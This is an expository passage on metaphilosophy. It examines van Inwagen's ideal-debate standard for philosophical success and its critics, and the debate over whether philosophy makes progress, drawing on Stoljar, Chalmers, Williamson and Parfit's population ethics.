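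Under the other standard, an argument succeeds if it converts an ideal opponent in a two-person debate. Van Inwagen doubts that any argument for a substantive thesis could convert a determined opponent, however rational. Fischer and Tognazzini (2007), in *Exploring Evil and Philosophical Failure*, agree that this standard is too demanding. A compatibilist could then use only premises that a committed incompatibilist accepts, and the incompatibilist can always reject whichever premise leads to compatibilism, which is another case of premise deniability.

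Van Inwagen dismisses both standards because no philosophical argument could meet them. Hanna (2014), in *Philosophical success*, offers a better reason: a philosopher can do good work without trying to convert every rational person or the other side's best advocate. Hanna later uses the same reason against van Inwagen's own standard.

### The ideal debate

By van Inwagen's preferred standard, an argument for a claim succeeds if a proponent could use it, under ideal circumstances, to bring an audience of ideal agnostics to believe the claim while an ideal opponent does everything possible to prevent this. As Hu explains in *Must a Successful Argument Convert an Ideal Audience?*, the debaters have the highest possible intelligence and the greatest philosophical and logical skill, and they evaluate every argument dispassionately. They have unlimited time, and if one wants a long digression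 whose relevance is unclear, the other cooperates.

The agnostics have the same abilities and patience as the debaters, whereas in AI debate the judge is weaker than the debaters. They start with no leaning toward either side. They want to know which side is right, don't mind which it is, and are willing to remain agnostic.

Under this arrangement, each debater has to consider whether the agnostics will accept a premise, but not whether his opponent will. The opponent therefore gains nothing by complaining that a premise begs the question against his view. He has to give the agnostics some reason to doubt the premise.

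Idealising the audience also avoids an odd result. If an argument were good only for the people it convinces, Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would be a good argument for mathematicians and a bad one for politicians who cannot follow it. Hu thinks it more natural to say that the proof is good and the politicians have not understood it.

Whether an argument meets this standard still depends on the period. Van Inwagen's agnostics share the common beliefs of our time and culture, some of which may be false. He says that an argument for the infinity of space might have convinced an ideal eighteenth-century audience but would not convince one today, because the opponent could point out that many scientists think space may be finite. So an argument can succeed even if its conclusion is false, and a successful argument can later stop being successful.

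### The inference from disagreement

Nobody can hold an ideal debate, so van Inwagen relies on the record of actual philosophy. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Able and well-informed people have examined the well-known arguments for substantive theses for a long time, in conditions close enough to those of an ideal debate.
2. If one of these arguments could convert an audience of ideal agnostics, then very probably more philosophers would accept its conclusion than now accept any substantive thesis.
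3. No substantive thesis has that much support.
4. So, very probably, none of the well-known arguments could convert an audience of ideal agnostics.
5. An argument that could not do so is a failure.
6. So, very probably, all the well-known arguments for substantive theses are failures.

Step 3 is true by definition, since no thesis can have more support than the best-supported one. Step 2 is more demanding than it looks. If realism about the external world counts as substantive, step 2 implies that a winning argument would very probably have raised support for its conclusion above the 82% that realism had in the 2009 survey.

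The conclusion also covers only well-known arguments. A new or little-read argument has not had the testing that step 1 describes. Van Inwagen's evidence therefore supports, at best, an induction from past arguments to future ones.

### The argument from evil

Van Inwagen's main example is the argument from evil, which he wants to show is a failure. Van Inwagen (2005), in *The Problem of Evil*, a handbook chapter with the same title as the book, imagines a debate between two characters, Atheist and Theist. Atheist is trying to convert the agnostics to atheism. Theist, at this stage, is only trying to stop her. The book's main version of her argument is short:

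1. The world contains vast amounts of truly horrendous evil.
2. If there were a God, it would not.
3. So there is no God.

Atheist supports the second premise by saying that a morally perfect being would want there to be no evil and an all-powerful one could bring that about. Theist replies that people often don't do things they want to do and could do. Suppose Alice's mother is dying in great pain, and Alice, a doctor, longs for the pain to end and could easily end it with a lethal dose of drugs. She may still hold back because she thinks killing her mother would be wrong. God might likewise have reasons for allowing evil.

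The theist must make it believable that such reasons exist, but he doesn't have to know what they are. Van Inwagen distinguishes a theodicy, a story about God's reasons that is put forward as true, from a defence, which is put forward only as a real possibility. He compares a defence to standing up for a friend who left her small children alone at night. You might suggest that one of them fell ill and your friend, who had no phone, went for help. You don't claim to know this happened, but it has to be a serious possibility, unlike a lawyer's suggestion that an unknown identical twin committed the crime, which would not raise real doubts in a jury.

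The defence in the book is an elaborate story about free will. In it, God guided evolution until it produced some very clever primates, then gave them reason and free will, because love requires free will. They misused their free will and separated themselves from God, with horrific results. God wants human beings to return to him freely, and they will do so only if they understand what separation from him means. If he removed most of the evil, they would not understand. Van Inwagen expects the ideal agnostics to say that, given that God exists, the rest of the story might well be true. They would then have to admit that Atheist's second premise might be false, and would remain agnostic.

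Atheist can then turn to a single horror, such as a fawn that dies in agony in a forest fire without anyone knowing. Even if God needed to allow a great deal of evil, the world would have been no worse without this one death. Van Inwagen's reply depends on vagueness. No exact amount of evil is the minimum needed for God's purpose, but God has to stop preventing evils somewhere. Similarly, taking one day off a ten-year prison sentence would make no difference to deterrence, but a court cannot keep repeating that reasoning until no sentence is left. Wherever God draws the line, he will allow some horrors that he could have prevented.

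Atheist has to convince the agnostics, while Theist only has to leave them in doubt. The roles would reverse if Theist offered an argument for God's existence, and van Inwagen's general claim implies that this argument would fail too. His verdict on the argument from evil therefore gives theists no advantage in the wider dispute.

The verdict also depends on what the agnostics think of libertarian free will, which the story requires. In van Inwagen's (2002) *The Problem of Evil and the Argument from Evil*, the lecture series behind the book, Theist casts doubt on compatibilism but doesn't have to refute it. But Hanna points out that most philosophers reject libertarianism. An ideal audience might find the case against libertarianism strong enough to think it probably false, and the story would then no longer be a serious possibility. David Lewis was harsher. According to a paper that Philip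 Kitcher put together after Lewis's death from notes and remembered conversation, the argument from evil succeeds conclusively unless one sets the standards for success "unreasonably high."

### Whether the criterion is too strict

Fischer and Tognazzini like the idea of addressing neutral agnostics but find it puzzling that van Inwagen settles on this standard. He rejects the first two standards because no philosophical argument would meet them, and then adopts a third that, on his own account, no argument for a substantive thesis meets either. He could answer that the third standard is suitably demanding and that philosophers' arguments fail to meet it. But if every such argument fails, it is not very interesting to learn that the argument from evil does.

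They propose that an argument should count as successful if it makes the agnostic more inclined to accept the conclusion, perhaps by some minimum amount. Suppose an agnostic starts out 50% confident that God exists. She thinks there is a 30% chance that the world would contain this much evil if God exists, and a 90% chance if he does not. Once she takes the evil into account, her confidence that God exists should fall to

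(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.25

She may not call herself an atheist at 25%, but the argument has clearly done something.

Van Inwagen anticipates part of this objection. He would count an argument as successful if it convinced neutral agnostics that God's existence is very improbable. But he believes that anything that prevents the argument from evil from making them atheists would also prevent it from doing this. Fischer and Tognazzini reply that smaller shifts in belief could still count as success. The calculation supports them, because an agnostic can agree that Theist's story might well be true while thinking that so much evil is less likely if there is a God than if there isn't.

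They acknowledge a difficulty with their own proposal. If a thesis is very likely to be true on the available evidence, even a poor argument might move a neutral listener a long way toward it. They suggest starting with an agnostic whose leaning already matches the evidence, but leave the details open. They also doubt that any single model fits all philosophical argument, since some arguments are valuable for clarifying a concept or showing people a puzzle they had missed.

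Hanna objects that van Inwagen never says how much evidence the audience of agnostics requires. Van Inwagen often compares the agnostics to a criminal jury and mentions proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Courts also use weaker standards, such as showing that a claim is more likely true than not, or substantially more likely. Hanna thinks the comparison is misleading because jurors need a very high standard when their verdict can send someone to prison, whereas the agnostics are only deciding what to believe.

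Hanna also questions the assumption that ideal agnostics would all respond in the same way. Perfect reasoning removes bias and incompetence, but two perfect reasoners might still differ over whether a premise seems true. He therefore proposes that an argument succeeds if enough of the audience would conclude that it meets the appropriate standard of evidence. He takes the appropriate standard to be the weakest one that would allow the argument to give people knowledge of its conclusion, if the conclusion is true. On this view, an argument that convinces most but not all ideal agnostics may be a qualified success.

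Hanna doesn't settle how many listeners an argument must convince or which standard is appropriate, so we cannot yet use his criterion to sort good arguments from bad ones. But it shows how much van Inwagen's result depends on requiring unanimity and perhaps near-certainty. Hanna adds that the claim that all arguments for substantive theses fail may itself be a substantive thesis. If it is, van Inwagen's argument for it would fail by his own criterion. The claim could still be true, and even probable, but van Inwagen would have to accept that an argument can give good reason to believe something without converting ideal agnostics.

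Van Inwagen's conclusion that no argument would convert an ideal agnostic also has the awkward consequence that a perfectly rational person who began without a view on free will, and had only arguments to go on, would never form one. Any ideal debater who does hold a view must hold it for some reason other than the arguments. Van Inwagen can accept at least part of this. Hanna notes that in earlier work van Inwagen considered some of his controversial philosophical beliefs justified, and suggested that people sometimes have an insight into a question that they cannot pass on. That explains how he can keep his own beliefs, but it does little to help an agnostic, who cannot tell which of several confident philosophers has the insight.

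### Whether ideal agnostics are possible

McGrath and Kelly (2017), in *Are There any Successful Philosophical Arguments?*, object that for some excellent arguments there could be no ideal agnostics. A short, obviously valid argument that starts from facts everybody knows and reaches an important philosophical conclusion would, in their view, be a perfect example of a successful argument. But perfect reasoners who already know the premises would have drawn the conclusion before the debate began. With no ideal agnostics to convert, the argument could not succeed by van Inwagen's criterion.

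Hu replies that people can know two things without ever thinking of them together. Most people know that flowers are the reproductive organs of plants and that mourners put flowers on graves, but few have concluded that mourners put reproductive organs on graves. A perfect logician would see the conclusion as soon as she considered both facts together, but she might never have considered them together. An argument could then convert her by getting her to do so.

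McGrath and Kelly could answer that van Inwagen gives his agnostics unlimited time and superhuman patience. The agnostics could consider every combination of two or three things they know. Someone with 10,000 beliefs would have about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three to check, but a person who never got bored or ran out of time could finish. Hu therefore suggests that the unlimited time should begin only when the debate does.

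This saves the criterion in most cases, but it makes success depend on what the agnostics happened to think about beforehand. It does not help with premises that ordinary people already consider together. Hu says that in those cases the ideal debaters would accept the conclusion, so no debate would arise, and that normal people would already accept it too. He adds that a listener who could not see for herself that the premises lead to the conclusion could be swayed only by rhetoric. That last claim seems wrong, because teachers regularly lead students through proofs that the students could not have found alone, and the students then understand why the conclusion follows.

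McGrath and Kelly's objection therefore reveals a flaw in the definition. The flaw matters less for the big questions, where the arguments are rarely of this kind. An ideal agnostic about physicalism, for example, can also remain agnostic about whether everything conceivable is possible, because that premise is not common knowledge.

### The price of a position and knockdown arguments

Lewis shared van Inwagen's doubts about conclusive arguments but thought arguments had a different use. He told readers they would find no knockdown arguments for his theories, and said philosophers hardly ever refute a theory conclusively, with Gödel and Gettier as possible exceptions. In his view, arguments show what else someone has to accept in order to keep a position, and philosophers then have to judge whether the position is worth keeping. Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as ours. He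 knew most people found this incredible, but he thought the theory explained enough about possibility and necessity to be worth believing.

This account explains how philosophers can learn from an argument that converts nobody. It also leaves much room for disagreement, because two people can agree exactly on a theory's drawbacks and still differ over whether to accept it. An ideal debate would make those drawbacks clear to everyone, but the audience might still divide unless perfect reasoners must also weigh them in the same way.

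Ballantyne asks whether Lewis and van Inwagen are right that philosophy has no knockdown arguments for substantive theses. He first considers defining a knockdown argument as one that all experts accept, but experts can be biased or unaware of a good argument. His own definition concerns what people *ought* to accept. An argument is knockdown if anyone who understood it, and had no reason to doubt that they did, would be strongly irrational to reject its conclusion. The condition about doubt allows for cases such as that of a woman who reasonably but wrongly believes she has taken a hallucinogenic drug, and so doubts that she understands the argument.

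Knockdown arguments in this sense can have false conclusions. Before Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity, the best physics plausibly gave people a knockdown argument that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, which physicists now reject. Such arguments can also fail to produce agreement if the people who hear them are biased.

Van Inwagen thinks geologists and historians have knockdown arguments and philosophers do not. Ballantyne replies that some of the facts these experts have established lead directly to philosophical conclusions. For example, the pianist Oscar Peterson was born in 1925, so the world did not begin five minutes ago. The earth rotates, so there is motion, which the ancient philosopher Zeno denied. If the historian's and the astronomer's arguments are knockdown, these seem to be as well. Anyone who rejects them should also doubt that history and astronomy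 have knockdown arguments.

In a reply, *On Knockdown Arguments* (2015), Keller objects that an argument can be knockdown in its own field and still beg the question when someone uses it for a philosophical conclusion. In Peterson's case, the biographer's readers take the past for granted, so a birth certificate settles the date for them. But someone who seriously wonders whether the world is five minutes old has to wonder about the certificate too, since it could have come into existence with everything else. Ballantyne had considered a related objection, that philosophers apply stricter standards than scientists do. He answered that if a philosophical claim meets the standards of science, philosophers should be pleased and need not care whether it meets a stricter one.

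Keller's objection is strong if the aim is to persuade a real agnostic about the past, but it is a weaker reason to deny that most people have excellent grounds for believing that the world is old. Like McGrath and Kelly's perfect argument, the example has a well-known premise and an obvious inference. Van Inwagen would have to take away people's knowledge of the premise to make them agnostic about the conclusion, and McGrath and Kelly deny that an argument's failure to persuade such people shows a flaw in it. In any case, few philosophers dispute the conclusions Ballantyne reaches this way, and geology and history don't provide a similarly quick way to answer questions about God or free will.

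### From actual philosophers to ideal ones

The inference from disagreement faces a separate problem, even if the criterion is sound. Chalmers, like McGrath and Kelly, argues that actual philosophers are too far from ideal for their disagreement to show what ideal listeners would conclude. This challenges steps 1 and 2 together. A simple calculation shows how much depends on it. Let S be the claim that some well-known argument for a thesis would win an ideal debate, and D the fact that philosophers still disagree about the thesis. Then

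P(S | D) = P(D | S) × P(S) / [P(D | S) × P(S) + P(D | not S) × P(not S)]

Suppose that, before we consider disagreement, there is a 50% chance that some philosophical argument would win an ideal debate, and that disagreement is 95% likely if none would. If philosophers would disagree only 10% of the time when a winning argument exists, their disagreement lowers the chance that one exists to about 10%. If they would disagree 70% of the time, it lowers the chance only to about 42%. Van Inwagen needs disagreement to be unlikely given a winning argument, roughly as in the first case.

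We have good reason to expect actual philosophers to keep disagreeing even about an argument that would win an ideal debate. Many of them took a side long ago, and van Inwagen himself says that failure to convert a committed opponent doesn't count against an argument. Ballantyne adds that philosophical arguments are easy to misunderstand because their language is often vague, and that far fewer people have worked on them than on scientific problems. He also raises the possibility that philosophers have no expertise about which substantive theses are true, only about such matters as what earlier philosophers said and whether an argument is valid. Van Inwagen has suggested elsewhere that human intelligence may be poorly suited to metaphysics. If he is right, actual philosophers are an even worse guide to how ideal ones would respond.

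Van Inwagen can point out that mathematicians usually come to agree about proofs even though they aren't ideal reasoners either, so human imperfection alone doesn't prevent agreement. Philosophers have also had centuries to correct misunderstandings of the most famous arguments. But a mathematician can normally check a proof one step at a time against rules that everyone accepts, while a philosopher has to judge whether a premise about possibility or free will is true. Bias and confusion can distort that judgement much more than they can distort the checking of a proof.

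Ideal conditions could also make the audience harder to convince. An ideal opponent would find every weakness in an argument, including some that actual critics have missed, so an argument that persuades many philosophers today might persuade no ideal agnostics. The record of disagreement is therefore weak evidence about ideal debates, and actual philosophers' flaws could make an argument seem either more or less persuasive than it would be in one.

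Chalmers suggests a standard between actual agreement in the profession and success in an ideal debate: an argument succeeds if it would persuade all competent agnostics. These are real people who understand the question and have not taken a side, so the evidence bears on this standard much more directly than on an ideal debate. Students who come to philosophy without firm views are probably the closest approximation. Each generation has studied the main arguments about free will, the mind and ethics, and then divided over the answers. The large share of theists among philosophers of religion suggests that some of those students may not have been neutral. But if any well-known argument on these questions could persuade every competent agnostic, generations of teaching it should have produced far more agreement than the surveys found.

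## The view that philosophical questions do get answered

Students who disagree about free will or the mind are arguing about questions that are open today. In *Philosophical progress*, Daniel Stoljar (2017) argues that philosophers have answered many of the questions their predecessors asked. He thinks people overlook this because a new question on the same subject soon replaces each answered one. He calls his position reasonable optimism, the view that philosophers have made progress on reasonably many of the big questions, though not all, and can expect to make more.

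### Topics and questions

Stoljar distinguishes the topics of philosophy from the questions people ask about them. Topics such as the relation between mind and body, the extent of human knowledge and the objectivity of morality have interested people in many periods and cultures. But the questions change, because what people ask about a topic depends on what else they believe. Similarly, historians have studied the fall of Rome for centuries, and nobody supposes that they are still asking the same questions as their predecessors.

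He uses this distinction against what he sees as the main argument for pessimism:

1. The big questions that philosophers debate today are the same ones they debated centuries ago.
2. Today's big questions are open.
3. So the old questions are still open, and philosophers have failed to answer them for centuries.

The conclusion follows, because a single question cannot be both open and answered. Stoljar therefore denies that the questions are the same. If he is right, the surveys show only that philosophers disagree about their current questions, as people do in every field. He still has to show that philosophers answered the old questions and didn't just lose interest in them.

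Stoljar's argument depends on an account of what a philosophical problem is. In *Is there Progress in Philosophy?*, a short version of his case, he says that many philosophical problems consist of three claims that cannot all be true. One claim, the boundary thesis, sets a limit on what can be true, known or reasonably believed. Another says that a certain thing would fall outside that limit, and the third says that it exists anyway. Solving such a "boundary problem" means finding out which claim to reject or modify. Stoljar thinks it is very often the boundary thesis.

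### Descartes's problem and its successor

His main example is the mind-body problem as René Descartes posed it in the *Meditations* (1641). Stoljar presents it as a conflict between these claims:

1. Every truth is about extension (the way things are spread out in space) or depends wholly on truths about extension.
2. Truths about thought, if there are any, are not about extension and do not depend wholly on it.
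3. There are truths about thought.

Descartes held that extension is the whole nature of matter, so for him the boundary thesis expressed materialism. He rejected the thesis and concluded that minds are not material. His argument required understanding matter and thought clearly enough to show that they are distinct, and geometry seemed to provide that understanding of matter. Antoine Arnauld, one of his first critics, objected that our conceptions of mind and body might leave something out. Descartes replied, in effect, that they left out nothing relevant.

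Later scientists and philosophers abandoned Descartes's account of matter. They came to think that matter fills space rather than being the same thing as space. Two balls of equal size and shape can differ in mass or electric charge. If matter has properties besides extension, perhaps including some that nobody has discovered, we can agree with Descartes that thought does not depend on extension alone and still suppose that it depends on matter. His argument then gives us no reason to reject materialism.

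The question was how thought can exist if everything depends on extension and thought does not. The answer is that not everything depends on extension, since even matter has other properties. This answer doesn't establish materialism, and it is closer to Descartes's own view than Stoljar's three claims suggest, because Descartes too denied that everything depends on extension. He thought minds were the exception. The later discovery that matter is also an exception undermines his argument for dualism.

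The successor question replaces extension with whatever physicists, chemists and biologists can describe. If every truth depends on truths of that kind, how can there be truths about what experiences feel like? In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn a further fact, which is what it is like to see red. The zombie argument concerns the same question. Stoljar counts the successor question as different from Descartes's because it assumes nothing about extension and concerns sensation, not thought in general. The answer to Descartes doesn't settle it, because the fact that matter has mass doesn't address Jackson's argument.

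### Hume, Quine and the causes of wars

Stoljar's other main example is David Hume's problem of induction. All the emeralds that anyone has observed are green, and we infer that all emeralds are green. Hume, on Stoljar's reading, assumed that a belief about matters of fact is reasonable only if it comes from perception or follows logically from beliefs that do. We can suppose without contradiction that some unobserved emerald is blue, so the inference fails this test, and Hume concluded that it is irrational. Almost all philosophers now reject the assumption. They think evidence that doesn't guarantee a conclusion can still support it, either by making it probable or because the conclusion explains the evidence.

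Here the solution is less complete than in Descartes's case. On a common reading, Hume also argued that we cannot defend induction by its past success, because that defence assumes the future will resemble the past, which is what is in doubt. Someone who says the evidence makes it probable that the next emerald is green has the same problem. When Bertrand Russell raised the problem of induction in 1912, he asked only whether past regularities make future ones probable, so he had already dropped the assumption that Stoljar finds in Hume. Chalmers lists Russell's version among the problems philosophers have not settled. He and Stoljar can both be right, since they are counting different questions.

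In *Philosophy* (2018), an Oxford University Press blog post, Stoljar adds two more recent cases. W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that people's behaviour must determine what their words mean, but also that it does not. A linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". This made it hard to see how words could have definite meanings. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have since largely given up the view that behaviour must determine meaning, and now ask different questions about how meaning fits into the natural world.

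The remaining case comes from the philosophy of history. Philosophers around 1960 wondered how an assassination could cause a war, given that causes require strict laws and no strict law connects assassinations with wars. Donald Davidson and others argued that the link between causes and laws is looser. On Davidson's account, a strict law must cover the two events under some description, perhaps in the language of physics, but that law need not mention assassinations or wars.

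In three of these four cases, the false assumption came from philosophers themselves, so a sceptic could say they were only correcting their own mistakes. But people often cannot tell a plausible assumption is mistaken until someone works out what follows from it, and Quine and Hume both did this unusually well.

### Whether the solved questions are the big ones

In his 2018 reply, *Is there progress in philosophy?*, Peter Slezak grants that there is progress on narrowly specified problems, but objects that Stoljar specifies them too narrowly. Descartes wanted to know how the mind fits with the physical facts, and philosophers still want to know this, whatever they now take those facts to be. Slezak thinks that distinguishing Descartes's problem from today's by their conceptions of matter is like attending to people's noses and freckles. He can recognise even Aristotle's question about soul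 and body as ours. He also objects that Stoljar relies on a theory of what problems are and avoids detailed historical evidence.

Stoljar argues that answers in every field raise further questions. A historian who traces the Second World War to the First can then ask what caused the First, but she has still answered her original question. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that raising a new question shows there was no progress.

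It is less effective against Slezak, who has in mind the broader question of whether the mind depends wholly on matter, whatever matter is like. That question has definite possible answers, which philosophers have disagreed about since Descartes, so it is more than a label for a subject. Scientists have settled some questions just as broad. Ancient Greek philosophers debated whether matter consists of atoms, and a few prominent scientists still doubted it in 1900, by which time "atom" had come to mean something quite different. Experiments over the next decade or so persuaded nearly all of the doubters. If scientists answered the old question about atoms despite the change in meaning, the change in our conception of matter doesn't show that the old question about the mind has gone away.

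A rate of success is also hard to infer from Stoljar's examples. He argues that philosophers will solve reasonably many problems because they have already solved reasonably many, but he chose the examples to show that solutions exist. *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* allows that some big questions, such as whether all people are equal and whether certain versions of idealism are viable, are no longer open because philosophers came to agree on them. Chalmers maintains only that philosophers have reached agreement on a smaller proportion of their big questions than hard scientists have.

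Christopher Daly, in the *Proceedings of the Aristotelian Society*, thinks it very implausible that philosophers have solved some of their problems unless the optimists can explain why philosophers keep disagreeing. Stoljar can answer that philosophers keep disagreeing about the mind because they keep asking new questions about it. This answer works where philosophers have clearly abandoned an earlier assumption, such as Descartes's account of matter. It works less well for broad disputes, such as whether free will is compatible with determinism, in which both sides still defend recognisable versions of the old answers.

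### Whether the solutions are merely negative

Van Inwagen and Chalmers both point out that the theses most philosophers accept are mostly negative. The problems Stoljar counts as solved might seem to be further examples, since in each case philosophers rejected something. Stoljar replies that if three claims cannot all be true, any solution has to reject at least one of them. He adds that giving up a limit on what can be true or reasonable opens possibilities that people had ruled out. The philosopher D. C. Stove wrote that abandoning Hume's assumption felt something like waking from a nightmare.

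This is right about problems that consist of conflicting claims. But people who ask what consciousness or knowledge is usually want a theory, and Stoljar accepts that philosophers should try to provide one. He adapts an idea from David Lewis, who thought that to explain an event is to give information about its causes. One piece of information can be better than another because it is more accurate, more specific, better supported or more relevant to what the questioner wants to know. Stoljar judges information about what things consist in by the same standards, and argues that philosophers now have better information about this than they used to.

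Stoljar's example is the view that a conscious state consists in being aware of properties, not simply having them. Someone who looks at a ripe tomato is aware of redness without being red. The view makes a positive claim, and according to Stoljar most of its opponents deny only that it covers every conscious state. Moods are a disputed case, because it isn't obvious what a gloomy person is aware of. But physicalists and dualists can both accept the view, so it doesn't settle whether consciousness is physical.

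### What philosophers knew in 2004

Timothy Williamson (2006), in *Must do better*, argues that philosophy makes progress, and his argument does not depend on deciding when two questions are the same. He says philosophers knew more about truth and realism than they had forty years earlier, because they had learned to state their ideas with much greater logical precision. He also claims more generally that philosophers knew much more in 2004 than in 1964, and much more in 1964 than in 1924. He acknowledges fundamental disagreement in most areas, but thinks the best theories had become far better developed. Banno (2025), in *must do better*, an online discussion of the essay, gives modal logic and the theory of truth as examples of undeniable progress.

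Modal logic is the logic of necessity and possibility. In the first half of the twentieth century, logicians had several rival sets of axioms for it and no agreed way of comparing them. Around 1960, Saul Kripke and others interpreted "necessarily P" as "P is true in every world that is possible relative to this one." On this interpretation, the axiom that whatever is necessary is true corresponds to the condition that every world is possible relative to itself. The more contentious axiom that whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary corresponds to the condition that if world B is possible relative to A, and C relative to B, then C is possible relative to A. Philosophers who disagreed about an axiom could now see which condition they disagreed about.

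The work on truth starts from an ancient paradox. It seems obvious that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white, and that the same pattern holds for every sentence. But let L be the sentence "L is not true." The pattern implies that L is true if and only if L is not true, which is a contradiction. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski proved that no consistent language with ordinary logic and the means to describe its own sentences can contain a word "true" that fits the pattern in every case.

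In 1975 Kripke showed how a language could contain its own word "true" if some sentences are neither true nor false. His construction begins with sentences that don't mention truth, such as "snow is white", and counts the correct ones as true. The next stage covers sentences about those, such as "'Snow is white' is true", and the process continues until a stage adds nothing new. The liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", never receives a value. Anyone who now proposes a theory of truth has to say how it deals with the liar sentence, and knows a good deal about the drawbacks of each option.

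Chalmers agrees with Williamson that philosophers have gained a lot of knowledge, but says it is mostly about smaller questions, such as what follows from what. The theory of truth supports his view, since philosophers still disagree about what truth is. In the 2009 survey, 51% of respondents favoured the view that a sentence is true if it corresponds to reality, while 25% favoured deflationism, roughly the view that there is nothing more to truth than the pattern above. Modal logic and the theory of truth are also unusually favourable examples, because philosophers can prove theorems in both areas. Williamson wants other philosophers to adopt standards more like those of mathematics, and thinks they can and must do much better.

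### Questions that became sciences

Another explanation of why philosophy looks stuck is that people stop calling questions philosophical once they have developed more precise ways of answering them. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics all grew out of philosophy in this way. Isaac Newton called his book on motion and gravity *Mathematical Principles of Natural Philosophy*, and much of the work on modal logic and truth now takes place in departments of mathematics and computer science.

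If philosophers started with 100 questions and found good methods for 60 of them, which then became part of new sciences, philosophy would be left with 40 unanswered questions. An observer might then conclude that philosophers never succeed, even though they had succeeded with 60% of the original questions.

The fate of Descartes's books is a real example. Slezak notes that the *Discourse on Method* was a preface to works on optics, meteorology and geometry. Few philosophy students read those works now, though they all read the *Meditations*. Scientists went on to master some of the subjects Descartes wrote about, and philosophers mostly teach his writing on the others.

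Chalmers calls this process disciplinary speciation. He thinks this account is partly right but gives several reasons why it is incomplete. The new sciences have often left the original big question open. Psychologists have learned a great deal about memory and perception without settling how the mind relates to the body, and linguists have not settled the deepest questions about meaning. Physicists and logicians have come closer, but arguably some of the biggest old questions remain open in their fields too.

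Chalmers also points out that we can measure convergence from a later date, such as 1809 or 1909, after physics had separated from philosophy. If someone responds that philosophers have converged little since then because the most tractable questions had already moved to other fields, they accept his central thesis and offer an explanation for it. Psychology, linguistics and other fields separated later, but he thinks the questions they resolved were too small a share of philosophy's big questions to close the gap with science. He also doubts that philosophy in today's sense deserves credit for physics, since the word "philosophy" used to cover a much broader field.

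Chalmers's most important objection is that the argument doesn't explain why these particular questions remain unsettled. It explains only why "philosophy" has become a name for unsettled questions, much as "unsolved crimes" is a name for crimes that nobody has solved. That name doesn't explain why the police failed to solve these crimes and not others. The difference might be luck, if all the questions are equally solvable and people happened to find methods for some of them first. Chalmers finds that implausible and looks for something distinctive about the questions that remain.

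An optimist can reply that people are bad at judging which questions will remain unanswerable. In 1835 Auguste Comte wrote that we would never learn the chemical composition of the stars, and within thirty years astronomers were determining it from starlight. Chalmers himself mentions formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning in language, and the science of consciousness as recent cases of philosophical questions moving into science. But he adds that neither has yet brought agreement on the biggest questions that came before it.

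Surprisingly, Stoljar largely rejects this line of thought. According to Slezak, he objects that it defines philosophy as the subject that does not progress. Slezak replies that philosophers kept the stubborn questions as a matter of historical fact, not definition. Stoljar can still accept that some questions moved to other fields, provided that philosophers also answered some that remained in philosophy. He makes this kind of claim about Hume, though physicists contributed a good deal in the case of Descartes.

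### Whether philosophy is an ordinary discipline

Stoljar has since put the issue in more general terms. In *Philosophical Methodology* (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, 2025), he reviews a book by John Bengson, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau and interprets them as defending a version of anti-exceptionalism, a term he takes from Williamson. On his account, anti-exceptionalists think that philosophy is an epistemologically standard discipline, meaning that it has the usual goals of inquiry, pursues them by the usual methods (perhaps adapted to its subject), and has some reasonable expectation of success.

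The requirement of a reasonable expectation of success is modest, because philosophers could meet it by occasionally solving a big problem, even if they converged far less than physicists do. Stoljar's examples are some evidence that they meet it. Chalmers could agree, because his central thesis is only that philosophers have converged less than scientists.

Herman Cappelen (2017) challenges that comparison in *Progress And Disagreement in Philosophy*. He doubts that anyone has good evidence that philosophers disagree unusually much. The PhilPapers surveys cannot show this because they covered only philosophers. Physicists also disagree widely in surveys about how to interpret quantum mechanics, and a survey made up mostly of such questions would make physics look divided too. It is also unclear how often philosophers who give different answers really disagree, since they may understand a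 word like "physicalism" differently. For the same reason, philosophers who give the same answer may disagree, so the surveys could understate disagreement as well as overstate it.

Cappelen's doubt is a good reason not to quantify the gap between philosophy and science. But some evidence of a gap doesn't depend on surveys or their choice of disputed questions. Van Inwagen concedes that physicists at the frontier disagree much as philosophers do, but points out that they also have a large body of settled theory that everyone uses. A physics student can spend years learning that theory before reaching a serious dispute, while a philosophy student meets serious disputes in the first week. Her teachers can present some results as settled, such as the failure of Descartes's account of matter or Tarski's theorem, but these rarely help her decide which side of those disputes is right.

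## Progress that does not require agreement

Philosophers are almost evenly split on how much progress their subject has made. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 46.6% of respondents said a little and 41.7% said a lot (cited in Keren 2023, *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy*). Some of this difference may come from what people count as progress. A student who never finds out whether physicalism is true can still learn which versions of it fail and what she must accept to keep the others. Several philosophers think this kind of learning is real progress, and some think it matters more than agreement.

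### A theorem about population

Philosophers who disagree about a big question can still agree that anyone who holds one view must give up another. Population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has unusually clear examples. Derek Parfit raised the central problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng turned it into a theorem in 1989. A simple version compares three populations in which each life has a score for how good it is for the person living it. A life at 100 is excellent, and a life just above 0 is barely worth living.

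| Population | Members | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million people at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
| A+ | the same 1 million people at 101, and 99 million others at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | the 100 million people in A+, all at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The argument needs three principles:

- Dominance addition: making everyone better off, while also adding people whose lives are worth living, makes an outcome better.
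- Non-anti-egalitarianism: if two populations are the same size, and one has a higher total, a higher average and perfect equality, that one is better.
- Transitivity: if Z is better than A+, and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

By dominance addition, A+ is better than A. By non-anti-egalitarianism, Z is better than A+. So, by transitivity, Z is better than A, even though everyone in A has an excellent life and everyone in Z has one barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. The conclusion doesn't depend on the particular numbers. With these scores, it follows for any number of extra people above 49 million, and if the lives in A were better still, it would follow with a larger number.

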